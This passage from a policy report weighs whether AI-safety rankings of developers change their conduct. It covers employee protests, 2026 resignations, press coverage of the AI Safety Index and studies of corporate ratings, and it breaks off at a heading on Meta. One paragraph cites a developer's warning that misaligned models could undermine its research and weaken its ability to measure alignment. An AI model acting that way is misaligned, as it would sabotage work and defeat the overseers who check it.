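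Applicants can also organise. In 2019 more than 1,200 American students pledged not to work for Palantir, a data analysis company, while it had contracts with US immigration authorities. Palantir kept the contracts. It could hire other graduates, as most developers could if students were the only ones refusing to join. But Palantir knew exactly why the students were refusing, whereas most rankings are weakened because firms don't know why applicants turn them down. A ranker could partly fix this by asking candidates who decline an offer because of a firm's grade to tell the recruiter so.

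### What staff protests have won

Employees have changed AI companies' decisions several times, though the concessions have varied a lot in size and in how long they lasted.

| Year | Company | What staff did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | About 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage | Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025 |
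| 2023 | OpenAI | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman | Altman returned within five days |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Departing staff objected to agreements that barred them from criticising the company | OpenAI released former staff from the agreements |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | About 200 signed a letter asking it to end military contracts | No known change |
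| 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Hundreds at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use | OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance but kept its Pentagon contract |

No ranking is known to have played a part in any of these protests. The first AI Safety Index came out in December 2024, after all but the last of them.

The revolt at OpenAI succeeded because nearly all the employees joined it and their threat to leave was credible. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, so they could have continued the same work together the following week. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. However, they were demanding the return of a chief executive whom the board had accused of lacking candour. Employees who own shares may resist a safety measure that would reduce the value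 of those shares.

Project Maven fit the leverage condition better. The contract was initially worth at least $9 million, a trivial sum for Google, although internal emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. About a dozen people resigned over it. Replacing them and calming thousands of others could well have cost more than the contract brought in. By 2024, military work was a bigger business for technology companies, and the signatories at DeepMind made up only about 5% of its staff.

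OpenAI's agreements with departing staff were the easiest thing for a company to give up. Some people stood to lose their shares if they refused to sign. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped them within days. It later published its policy on raising concerns, one of the things the AI Safety Index credits. Pressure from a few determined people and one news story led OpenAI to make the kind of change that the leverage condition predicts is easy.

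The 2026 letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, is the closest that staff have come to using a ranking. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, it asked Google and OpenAI to hold to two limits that Anthropic had already set. The comparison made it hard for managers to call the request impractical. Staff could make it themselves because the dispute was widely reported, but they would need a ranker's help to compare something less visible, such as how each developer investigates safety incidents. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, also put pressure on the company by resigning over the Pentagon contract in March.

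### The resignations of 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and, as AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports, left the industry altogether. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage of development that gives a model most of its general abilities. In a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

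There is no sign that a ranking influenced him. His verdict also fits poorly with the AI Safety Index, where the two companies he condemned have the two best grades. Someone who thinks the whole race is reckless gets little from learning which competitor has the higher grade.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, including Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards and left in February. Coxon's warning was different because senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low.

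The resignation also led a former colleague, Benton, to speak out. He had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems, and wrote that Coxon's post made him want to explain himself sooner. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety.

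An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* said the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models together. Anthropic did not promise to slow down by itself. Mowshowitz likewise reads the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but will slow down only if its competitors do. One resignation, even with Hubinger's support, hurt Anthropic far less than a pause would have. Its shares still sold above the planned price range ten weeks later.

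David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. No ranking is known to have influenced Robinson, but his departure matters to rankers because they base their grades partly on reports like his. They could ask people in his position which statements in such reports deserve an outside check.

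### Giving staff something to use

Most employees who worry about a developer's conduct stay and raise the matter with a manager or at a company meeting, where a vague complaint is easy to deflect. They can make the complaint specific by citing SaferAI's study of safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give each of the 12 companies a score on each of the 65 criteria, along with the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

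They found, for example, that only Anthropic gave details of an executive responsible for risk, and that seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit. An employee at one of the seven could ask the chief executive why the company has no internal auditors to check its safety promises when some competitors do. As Stelling and colleagues point out, if one developer makes a commitment, that is evidence against another's claim that the same commitment is impractical.

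An employee can also find out whether the company does what its framework promises, which a ranker can't. In California, a company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general or to managers with the authority to deal with it. It doesn't protect someone who sends confidential files to the publisher of a scorecard. A ranker who wants help from staff should therefore explain the legal routes clearly and never ask for documents.

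Anthropic's employees also have a small formal power, because the founders need their support to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff who agreed with the Trust could presumably withhold that support, so they are worth informing before any such vote as well as when they are looking for another job.

### Whether worried staff should leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model out. He also says he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He implies that employees who stay in order to do good should ask whether they are doing the same.

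Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, since people inside have much more information and far more resources than the public. Those who stay add that if they left, the company would replace them with someone less worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 although he thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he hoped to help shape the character of its models.

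*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the critics most likely to make it improve. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. After Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, the company broke up their team. OpenAI might have broken it up anyway, and its treatment of the team was part of why Leike left, so the case doesn't show that staying would have worked.

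Coxon's comments to *TIME* give a reason to doubt that employees who stay have much influence. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon describes colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as they could. People who think this way put little pressure on anyone. Hubinger is a partial counterexample, since his public agreement with Coxon carried extra weight because he was still an employee.

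The case for leaving the industry is stronger for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose work made a developer's models more capable, than for a safety researcher, who might have found a dangerous flaw by staying. A ranker who addresses "AI researchers" as one audience will therefore give some of them bad advice. The case for leaving a developer also depends on where people go. Benton moved to an organisation that checks developers from outside, where knowing how Anthropic works should be useful.

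Bengio has an interest in recruiting people to his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says it lacks time and people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, that would pay about 170 people for a year and leave nothing for computers, so most of those who join will have to accept much lower pay. The Swedish pay records and the experiments with online freelancers suggest that some skilled people accept less for work they believe in, though none of the studies involved a pay cut from a million dollars a year.

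### Why the top-ranked developer may gain

A ranking of developers encourages people to move to the highest-ranked one. Suppose 100 researchers leave OpenAI because of its grade, and 90 of them join Anthropic while the other ten leave frontier AI. OpenAI now has a strong reason to improve, but the number of people building frontier AI has fallen by only ten, and Anthropic may produce a more capable model sooner.

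Coxon, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and continued doing pretraining research there. For months, the main effect of that reputation was that a skilled researcher worked for one competitor instead of another.

A ranking that moves staff between developers can still be worthwhile if it makes them compete on safety. If OpenAI lost 100 researchers, it might accept an outside audit, or it might raise pay, which is simpler and doesn't require agreement that its grade was fair. Anthropic would only need to stay ahead of OpenAI, whether or not it met any particular standard.

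A ranker that would rather reduce the amount of frontier work could publish a minimum standard alongside the grades and name the developers that fail it, even if all of them do. It could also list other organizations where the same skills are useful, such as METR, LawZero and government testing institutes. The Future of Life Institute's overall grades don't come with advice on where to work, so a reader could take Anthropic's first place as a recommendation to apply there.

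### What a few departures cost

Staff have more leverage than most audiences because each key employee is worth so much to a developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a senior researcher at a developer of Anthropic's size earns $5 million a year and does work worth $15 million. If the researcher leaves over the developer's bad grade and the post stays empty for six months, the developer loses $7.5 million of work and saves $2.5 million in pay, for a net loss of $5 million. A $10 million signing bonus for a replacement brings the total cost of the departure to $15 million.

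| Request | Cost to the developer | Departures that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | $0.5 million | 1 |
| Pay for an outside audit of past safety promises | $5 million | 1 |
| Delay a model by two weeks | $260 million | 18 |

The first and last costs come from earlier examples, and the audit cost is a guess that includes staff time. Losing one senior researcher would cost more than either of the cheaper requests.

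The leverage condition also requires an estimate of how many people would leave. Suppose the developer has 200 such researchers, half of them see and trust the grade, and 2% of that half leave. The developer would lose two people, at a cost of $30 million. If agreeing to the audit would persuade one of them to stay, it would save $15 million and cost $5 million, so the developer should agree to it. The delay would cost more than it saved even if both stayed.

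A bad grade could affect a developer as much by raising pay as by causing departures. If the developer spends $5 billion a year on staff and the grade forces it to pay 1% more, that adds $50 million a year. Managers would struggle to trace the increase to the grade, though, because competition from Meta and others pushes pay up far more.

The example probably understates what a large group could do. The first researcher to leave a team is easier to cover for than the tenth, and when a whole team leaves, investors and customers also start to worry. At OpenAI in 2023, losing 700 people at once would have threatened the company's survival. A ranker who can help 20 researchers make the same request together will achieve more than one who prompts 20 separate resignations over two years.

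### If AI does more of the research

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz thinks using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if this fails.

This would weaken the leverage of most staff. In the example, suppose AI systems could do two thirds of the missing researcher's work. The developer would lose $2.5 million of work during the six months and save the same amount in pay, so the empty post would cost it nothing. If it decided not to replace the researcher, it would also avoid the $10 million bonus. Preventing the resignation, which was previously worth the cost of an outside audit, would no longer be worth even the cost of a whistleblowing policy.

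The people who direct and check the AI systems may become harder to replace for a while. Anthropic warns in the same filing that misaligned models could undermine its research and that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. A researcher who can tell when a model's safety results are wrong would then be extremely valuable. But there may be few such people, and a developer can afford to pay a few people very high salaries. A smaller staff would also leave fewer witnesses to a broken safety promise. A ranker who wants to work through researchers should therefore start while developers still need many of them.

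## Getting press coverage and making it count

Press coverage of a ranking works mainly by reaching the researchers, customers and fund managers who can withhold labour, orders or money from an AI developer. In the leverage condition, this coverage raises p, the chance that an audience sees and trusts the grade.

Executives and legislators may also react to the coverage itself. Executives dislike reading that their company is irresponsible and may change something before any customer complains, while legislators can open an investigation or propose a law. In one case that involved no ranking, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them, and Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story appeared.

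### What Newsweek's ranking did to share prices

In 2009 Newsweek ranked the 500 largest US companies by environmental performance. *Do investors care about green ratings*, by Lyon and Shimshack, compares the share prices of the top 100 with those of the other 400, allowing for market movements, differences between industries and other news. The top 100 returned 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points more. By the end of the week, the average company in the top 100 had gained about $100 million in value relative to the average company in the other 400.

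Responsible investors could already get the data behind the ranking. Lyon and Shimshack suggest that investors either expected other people to react to the ranking or found a simple rank easier to use than the data. The overall rank affected prices, but the separate scores for environmental impact, green policies and reputation did not, even when they contained newer information.

Lyon and Shimshack also found evidence that investors had in mind the reactions of activists and regulators more than those of consumers, business customers or employees, though they call it only suggestive. If they are right, a ranker should send its press coverage to legislators' staff as well as to purchasing departments.

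MSCI's downgrades took months to affect share prices, perhaps because they reach far fewer people than a national magazine does. But the Newsweek result covers one week and doesn't show that any company changed its conduct.

Later rankings may have worked differently. *Sustainable development news and stock market reaction* (Gao and Tran, 2021) found that share prices generally fell after Newsweek's 2017 ranking, apparently because of the companies that scored zero. A similar reaction to the AI Safety Index would affect the three companies with an F, but none of them is separately listed on a stock exchange.

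### Whether an incident does more than a grade

In *Does Money Talk* (2022), Gantchev, Giannetti and Li studied what companies around the world did after bad news about particular incidents, such as pollution or poor working conditions, between 2007 and 2016. Their data came from RepRisk, a firm that searches more than 80,000 sources for such reports.

Over the five days around a report, share prices fell by only about 0.1% more than market movements would predict. Investors who favoured responsible companies owned about 5% of a typical company, and they cut that stake by 0.17 percentage points in a quarter with an average amount of bad news. Even so, companies that had more of these investors, and that paid their managers partly in shares, improved more than others over the next three years.

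The paper's abstract makes the improvement look bigger than it was. It gives figures of 7.2% for environmental and social scores and 36.5% for greenhouse gas emissions, but both are percentages of the average three-year change. The 7.2% is 0.37 points on a 100-point scale, and the 36.5% does not mean that emissions fell by a third.

The more persuasive evidence is that companies improved on the particular problem in the news. After bad press about emissions, for instance, companies with more responsible investors had fewer new emissions incidents. Incidents are likely to fall somewhat after any bad year, but that alone wouldn't explain why they fell more at these companies. Having more customers in countries that care about such issues made no consistent difference.

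By contrast, *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* found no environmental or social improvement after MSCI downgrades. Berg and colleagues suggest that news of an incident can move prices faster because it gives investors new information about the business. The two studies covered different countries and used different data and methods, so they don't prove that news of incidents works better than grades. It is still plausible, because a company in the news for a chemical leak doesn't have to work out what to fix, as it would after getting a C.

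AI developers pay their managers and staff heavily in shares, which is one of the conditions for improvement that Gantchev and colleagues identified. It is less clear that investors who care about safety own much of any developer.

To get press coverage, a ranker can publish one specific, checkable failing alongside each company's grade and keep its evidence up to date between editions. When a model causes harm, journalists want to know that day whether the developer had promised to prevent it, and a ranker that has read every developer's safety framework can tell them.

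### Who covered the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute lists NBC News, *Nature* and *The New Yorker*, along with the newspapers mentioned earlier, among the outlets that featured the December 2025 edition of its index. The list doesn't distinguish articles about the index from articles that only mention it in passing.

Many of the articles were copies. Kachwala (2025) covered the December edition for Reuters in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*. BNN Bloomberg (2025) ran the same text under the same headline, and the Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters text as *Study warns top AI firms fall short of global safety standards*.

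The news agency AFP had the widest reach in July 2026. Its *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also appeared in Portuguese in a Brazilian newspaper and in Spanish in Paraguay's La Nación, as *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026). Here & Now's radio item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) is on the websites of stations in Memphis and Iowa, with the same story number and 83-word text. A ranker who counts each station's page as a separate story will overestimate journalists' interest, though copies do bring in more readers.

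Several journalists did more of their own reporting. Kulp (2025) interviewed Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute for *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, a Tech Brew article that Fortune republished. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* (2025) included replies from OpenAI and Google. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) included comments from Tegmark and Mistral. For *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) interviewed Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the index.

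Coverage of both editions was mostly over within a week, though a few articles came later. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025) came out 12 days after the Reuters story. TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026), a Spanish site's rewrite, appeared 13 days after the July edition. With two editions a year, the index is out of the news for about five months at a time. Most contracts come up for renewal and most job offers arrive during those gaps, so a ranker needs to have its letters to funds, buyers and job boards ready on publication day.

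### What the headlines stressed

| Source | Date | Main point of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Kachwala | 3 December 2025 | The industry falls short |
| Kulp | 5 December 2025 | Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did especially badly |
| The Independent | 9 December 2025 | The "most harmful" AI |
| Mexico Business News | 15 December 2025 | The industry falls short |
| Axios | 7 July 2026 | Companies weakened their promises |
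| Here & Now | 7 July 2026 | Companies weakened their promises |
| AFP | 7 July 2026 | The industry falls short |
| Krishan | 9 July 2026 | The "safest" company has a reported link to a deadly strike |
| TIC's en la Web | 20 July 2026 | Nobody got above a C+ |

The most common message in the coverage was that the whole industry had failed. This gives customers no reason to leave one developer for another, because it blames every developer. It is more useful for persuading legislators, since it suggests that competition won't solve the problem. Tegmark used his interview with Kulp to call for an American regulator that would approve AI models before companies could sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. It is unclear whether the index has influenced any legislator.

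Letter grades are easy to report, but readers easily misread them. TIC's en la Web told owners of websites and online shops, the kind of business customers a ranker wants to reach, that the C+ was the safety grade of the company receiving their customers' data. But the grade mostly reflects matters other than privacy. Letters can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December to a C in July because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28.

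Changes in rank give reporters something new to write about with each edition. The South African broadcaster eNCA's copy of the AFP story, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, mentions in its second sentence that Meta rose two places and xAI fell three. The institute has encouraged such stories by titling its own July 2025 press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). This kind of headline puts more pressure on the company that fell behind than "nobody passed" does, because its managers and staff can see which competitor overtook them.

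The Independent's headline was wrong because the index grades companies' safety practices and can't be used to identify the most harmful AI. A ranker can reduce such mistakes by offering journalists an accurate headline that is just as short.

Axios and Here & Now led with the finding that leading developers had weakened their safety promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. This finding about conduct is closer to an incident than to a grade, and it shows what each company needs to put right. But restoring those pledges is one of the hardest changes a ranker could ask for. Leading with an easily fixed omission, such as a missing whistleblowing policy, might bring less coverage but more change.

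### How the companies replied

Asked about the December edition, Google DeepMind told Kachwala that it would keep improving safety as its models advanced, and sent The Independent nearly the same sentence. OpenAI said it tested its models rigorously. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond to Reuters. None of the published replies disputed a specific finding or promised a specific change.

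In July, Mistral challenged the method, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. Customers who already prefer open models may find these arguments convincing, so a ranker should have an answer ready.

Axios gave readers another reason for doubt by pointing out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Adding a respected reviewer who is less worried would make that objection harder to make.

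Executives may care about the grades even when their companies' public replies are bland. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and he saw most companies' willingness to answer it as a sign that they care. That is some evidence of concern for reputation, but five companies answered in both December and July. Meta joined and xAI dropped out, although Kulp's headline had named both among the worst.

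### Whether developers advertise their grades

It is unclear whether any developer has used its grade in marketing, recruitment or a prospectus. Anthropic has the most to gain from doing so, but it did not comment when TIME covered the first edition, in which it ranked first with a C, or when Reuters covered the December 2025 edition, in which it also ranked first.

Anthropic would find a C+ awkward to advertise, even if no other company did better. Advertising it would also mean accepting the institute's authority, which would make a later fall in the grade more embarrassing. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic instead assesses itself against five aims drawn from its charter, with closing comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. An outside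 grade would help readers check that progress, so a ranker might ask Anthropic to include one next year, along with the accompanying criticisms.

Advertising a grade could also attract suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) asks what the companies stand to gain from warning about their own technology. *The MisAnthropic Statement* later accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors.

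A ranker that doesn't want to give companies free publicity can set conditions on how they use its ratings. For most of its history, the American magazine *Consumer Reports* refused to let manufacturers use its ratings in advertisements. The publisher of an AI ranking could instead require any company that quotes its own grade to also quote the ranking's worst finding about it. The publisher would struggle to stop a company from stating its rank as a fact, but journalists would notice if the company broke the rule.

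### The top-ranked company and the school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Krishan credits *The Washington Post* with first reporting a link to Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He added that even using it in such a strike would not break the company's rules, because a human made the final decision. Nong criticizes Anthropic's rules for restricting certain uses of Claude, such as fully autonomous weapons, without considering the results of the uses they allow.

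The July 2026 index ranked Anthropic first but also published its reviewers' criticism of the company's "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to Minab. Press coverage of the index is therefore a rough test of whether a top rank protects a company from bad news.

First place didn't protect Anthropic from Krishan, who built the headline and opening on the contrast between the "safest" company and the dead schoolgirls. The AFP story in La Nación followed Anthropic's C+ with the criticism of its military work. It noted reports that the US government had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, but did not mention the school. Axios discussed military work as an industry-wide problem and left out the strike. In this small set of articles, first place gave one writer a better story and made no obvious difference to the others.

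The press had reported the link four months earlier, so the ranking did not uncover it. The institute also included Minab in its findings, so reporters didn't have to make the connection themselves. A fairer test would need a lower-ranked developer with a reported link to a similar strike.

Research on carmakers suggests that scrutiny is the more likely result. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that after recalls in the US car market, carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty, because buyers had expected more of them. If AI customers react the same way, ranking first means Anthropic would lose more business over its next failure, which gives it a reason to prevent one. This incentive works only if people hear about the failure, so a ranker should do what the institute did in July and publish the worst findings about the winner together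 with its rank.

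## Testing whether a ranking changed a company's conduct

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade in the AI Safety Index rose from a D to a D+. Embarrassment over the D may have made Meta more careful, but a new law, new managers, a better-graded rival or a scandal may also have done so. The reviewers may also have graded the same conduct more leniently the second time. A ranker who takes credit for every rise will keep spending money on channels that don't work.

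### Scores that rise without any change in conduct

A low score can rise through mean reversion even if the company's conduct doesn't change. A score depends partly on luck, such as which reviewers graded the company and what evidence the staff found, and bad luck usually doesn't repeat.

The size of the rise depends on the ranking's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between companies. If conduct and the average both stay the same:

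**expected rise = (1 − reliability) × distance below the average**

If a ranking's scores have a reliability of 0.7, a company one point below the average should rise by 0.3 points in the next ranking even if its conduct stays the same, and a company one point above should fall by the same amount.

DeepSeek was almost exactly one point below the average in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's scores for that edition and the next two.

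| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | Last two editions |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | All three |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | Last two editions |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | July 2026 only |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | First two editions |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | All three |
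| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | Never |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | Never |
| Average without Alibaba Cloud | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 | |

Most of the 0.65-point rise in DeepSeek's score over five months can be explained without any change in the company's conduct. The average score rose by 0.24 points, and if the scores have a reliability of 0.7, mean reversion would add another 0.31. That leaves only 0.10 points for anything DeepSeek did. By July 2026, DeepSeek had lost most of the 0.65-point gain.

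The 0.7 is an assumption, because nobody has published the index's reliability. Across the eight companies, the December and July scores have a correlation of 0.96, but nearly all of that comes from the wide gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.14, so their order in December barely predicted their order in July. Five companies are too few for a precise figure, but a ranker shouldn't make much of Meta's climb from sixth place to fourth.

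The grading also changed between the two editions. Two reviewers left, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The institute could measure how much these changes affected the grades by asking the current reviewers to grade the December evidence without seeing the old grades. It could also publish each reviewer's grades, which it keeps confidential, to show how far the reviewers disagree.

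### What companies did when a rater began to cover them

The best evidence on whether ratings change conduct comes from KLD, which scored companies for responsible investors. It extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest listed American companies in 2001 and the next 2,000 in 2003. KLD chose them by size, so companies could not volunteer and were not picked for their behaviour.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study several hundred companies. They compared the toxic emissions of newly rated and unrated companies, using figures that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. KLD did not produce these figures, so more lenient scoring by a KLD analyst could not make a company appear to improve.

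Companies with a poor first rating cut their emissions more than unrated companies or those with better ratings. Chatterji and Toffel's *Shamed and Able* (2007), an earlier version covering more than 650 companies, found the largest cuts among poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply. These companies polluted a lot relative to their revenue, so they had plenty of waste to eliminate. Poorly rated companies in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from a clean record, also responded more. The leverage condition predicts both results.

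Emissions can revert to the mean as well, so the fairest comparison is with unrated companies that were just as dirty.

A ranking may also influence companies through their competitors. In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and identified each one's competitors by comparing product descriptions in annual reports. They tested whether a company polluted less when KLD rated more of its competitors.

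Among rated companies, the poorly rated ones responded to their competitors' ratings only in highly competitive or heavily regulated industries, while the others responded in every industry. Unrated companies responded only in heavily regulated industries. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings work best alongside regulation and competition, and are a poor substitute for either.

Their estimates look too large to take literally. On average, a rise of one percentage point in the share of rated competitors went with a 6.6% fall in emissions, so a rise of ten points would cut emissions by about half. The direction of the effect is more credible. They also checked whether companies were merely lying about their emissions. If so, the reported cuts should have been smaller in states that inspected factories more often, and they weren't. But KLD did not assign ratings at random, so something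 else that competitors had in common could still explain part of the result.

A good ranking can also lead a company to behave worse. In the early 1990s KLD labelled large companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the labelled companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and the others didn't change theirs.

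Mean reversion would also make generous companies give less, but the gap between the two groups had lasted many years before KLD's rating, so a few unusually generous years probably don't explain the fall. Lewis and Carlos think managers feared that shareholders would see the label as a sign of waste. Analysts and big investors did later penalise companies with favourable ratings. Average giving ended up close to KLD's cutoff, so some companies may have learned how little they needed to give.

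None of these studies shows which audience caused the response. A polluter might have worried about investors, customers, staff, neighbours or regulators. The stronger response in regulated industries only hints that concern about regulators drove it, because the researchers observed companies' actions but not their managers' concerns.

### Five tests of a claimed success

A ranker who thinks a grade changed a developer's conduct can check the claim against five questions:

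1. **Timing.** Did the company act after it learned of the grade?
2. **Specificity.** Did it do what the ranker asked for, or something that many others were also asking for?
3. **Cost.** Did the change cost the company enough to show that the ranking has real influence?
4. **Rival explanations.** Did a law, a scandal, a competitor or a new manager give the company another reason to act?
5. **Comparison group.** Did similar companies without the grade, or with the same grade, do the same thing?

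A success rarely passes all five. The ethical AI coalition's campaign, for example, fails the fourth because ChatGPT appeared in the middle of it.

### Companies that began answering the survey

The clearest response to the AI Safety Index is that more developers now answer its survey. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered for the July 2025 edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in December, and Meta answered for the first time in 2026. The announcement of the December edition, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), makes the change sound bigger by reporting that five companies took part "for the first time", although three of them had taken part in July.

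The timing fits, since all three newcomers had already received grades. The response is also very specific to the ranking, because no law requires a company to fill in this survey. In December the Future of Life Institute asked Meta by name to complete it, and Meta did so at the next opportunity. It is hard to think of another explanation, though companies may have had some of the answers ready because of new disclosure laws.

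Poor grades don't reliably persuade a company to cooperate. In the comparison group, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also received poor grades and requests to complete the survey, but neither has ever answered, and xAI stopped answering.

The survey's 35 questions also take little work to answer, perhaps a few weeks of staff and lawyers' time. Responding shows that some developers care about the ranking, but it doesn't make their models any safer.

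A company can raise its grade by answering a ranker's survey, without changing its conduct. The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gives a zero wherever it has no information. Google DeepMind has not published its policy, yet it averages 5.6, largely because it described the policy in the survey. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish theirs, average 5.7 and 5.4. A ranker who wants to measure conduct should therefore report separately how much of each rise came from new information about practices already in place.

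### Whistleblowing policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

The index credits OpenAI for publishing its whistleblowing policy, but this change fails the first test. The policy's file name contains "202410", which suggests October 2024. The first edition of the index came out on 11 December 2024, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*.

The scandal over OpenAI's non-disparagement terms is also a strong rival explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI published the policy only after the press had exposed those terms, so the company had a reason to act before anyone had graded it. None of the other six companies in that edition had published a full policy, which also suggests that the scandal mattered more than any general pressure on the industry.

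Anthropic is a better case. By early November 2025 it had told the Future of Life Institute about its whistleblowing policy and promised in writing to publish a version soon. It then published a policy dated February 2026, as the institute had wanted. A written promise to the ranker before the change is about the clearest evidence we could expect of a ranking's influence.

Even here, the law is another possible explanation. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic had signed, gives publishing the whistleblowing policy on the company's website as an example of good practice. Anthropic had to prepare a reporting system anyway, so publishing the policy probably took very little extra work.

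Google DeepMind faced the same laws and the same index, and described its policy to the institute at about the same time, but has still not published it. The laws and the ranking together were therefore not enough to make a company publish its policy. The institute could ask the people at Anthropic who made the promise what prompted it, and ask Google DeepMind's managers why they have not published theirs.

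### Meta's move from D to D+

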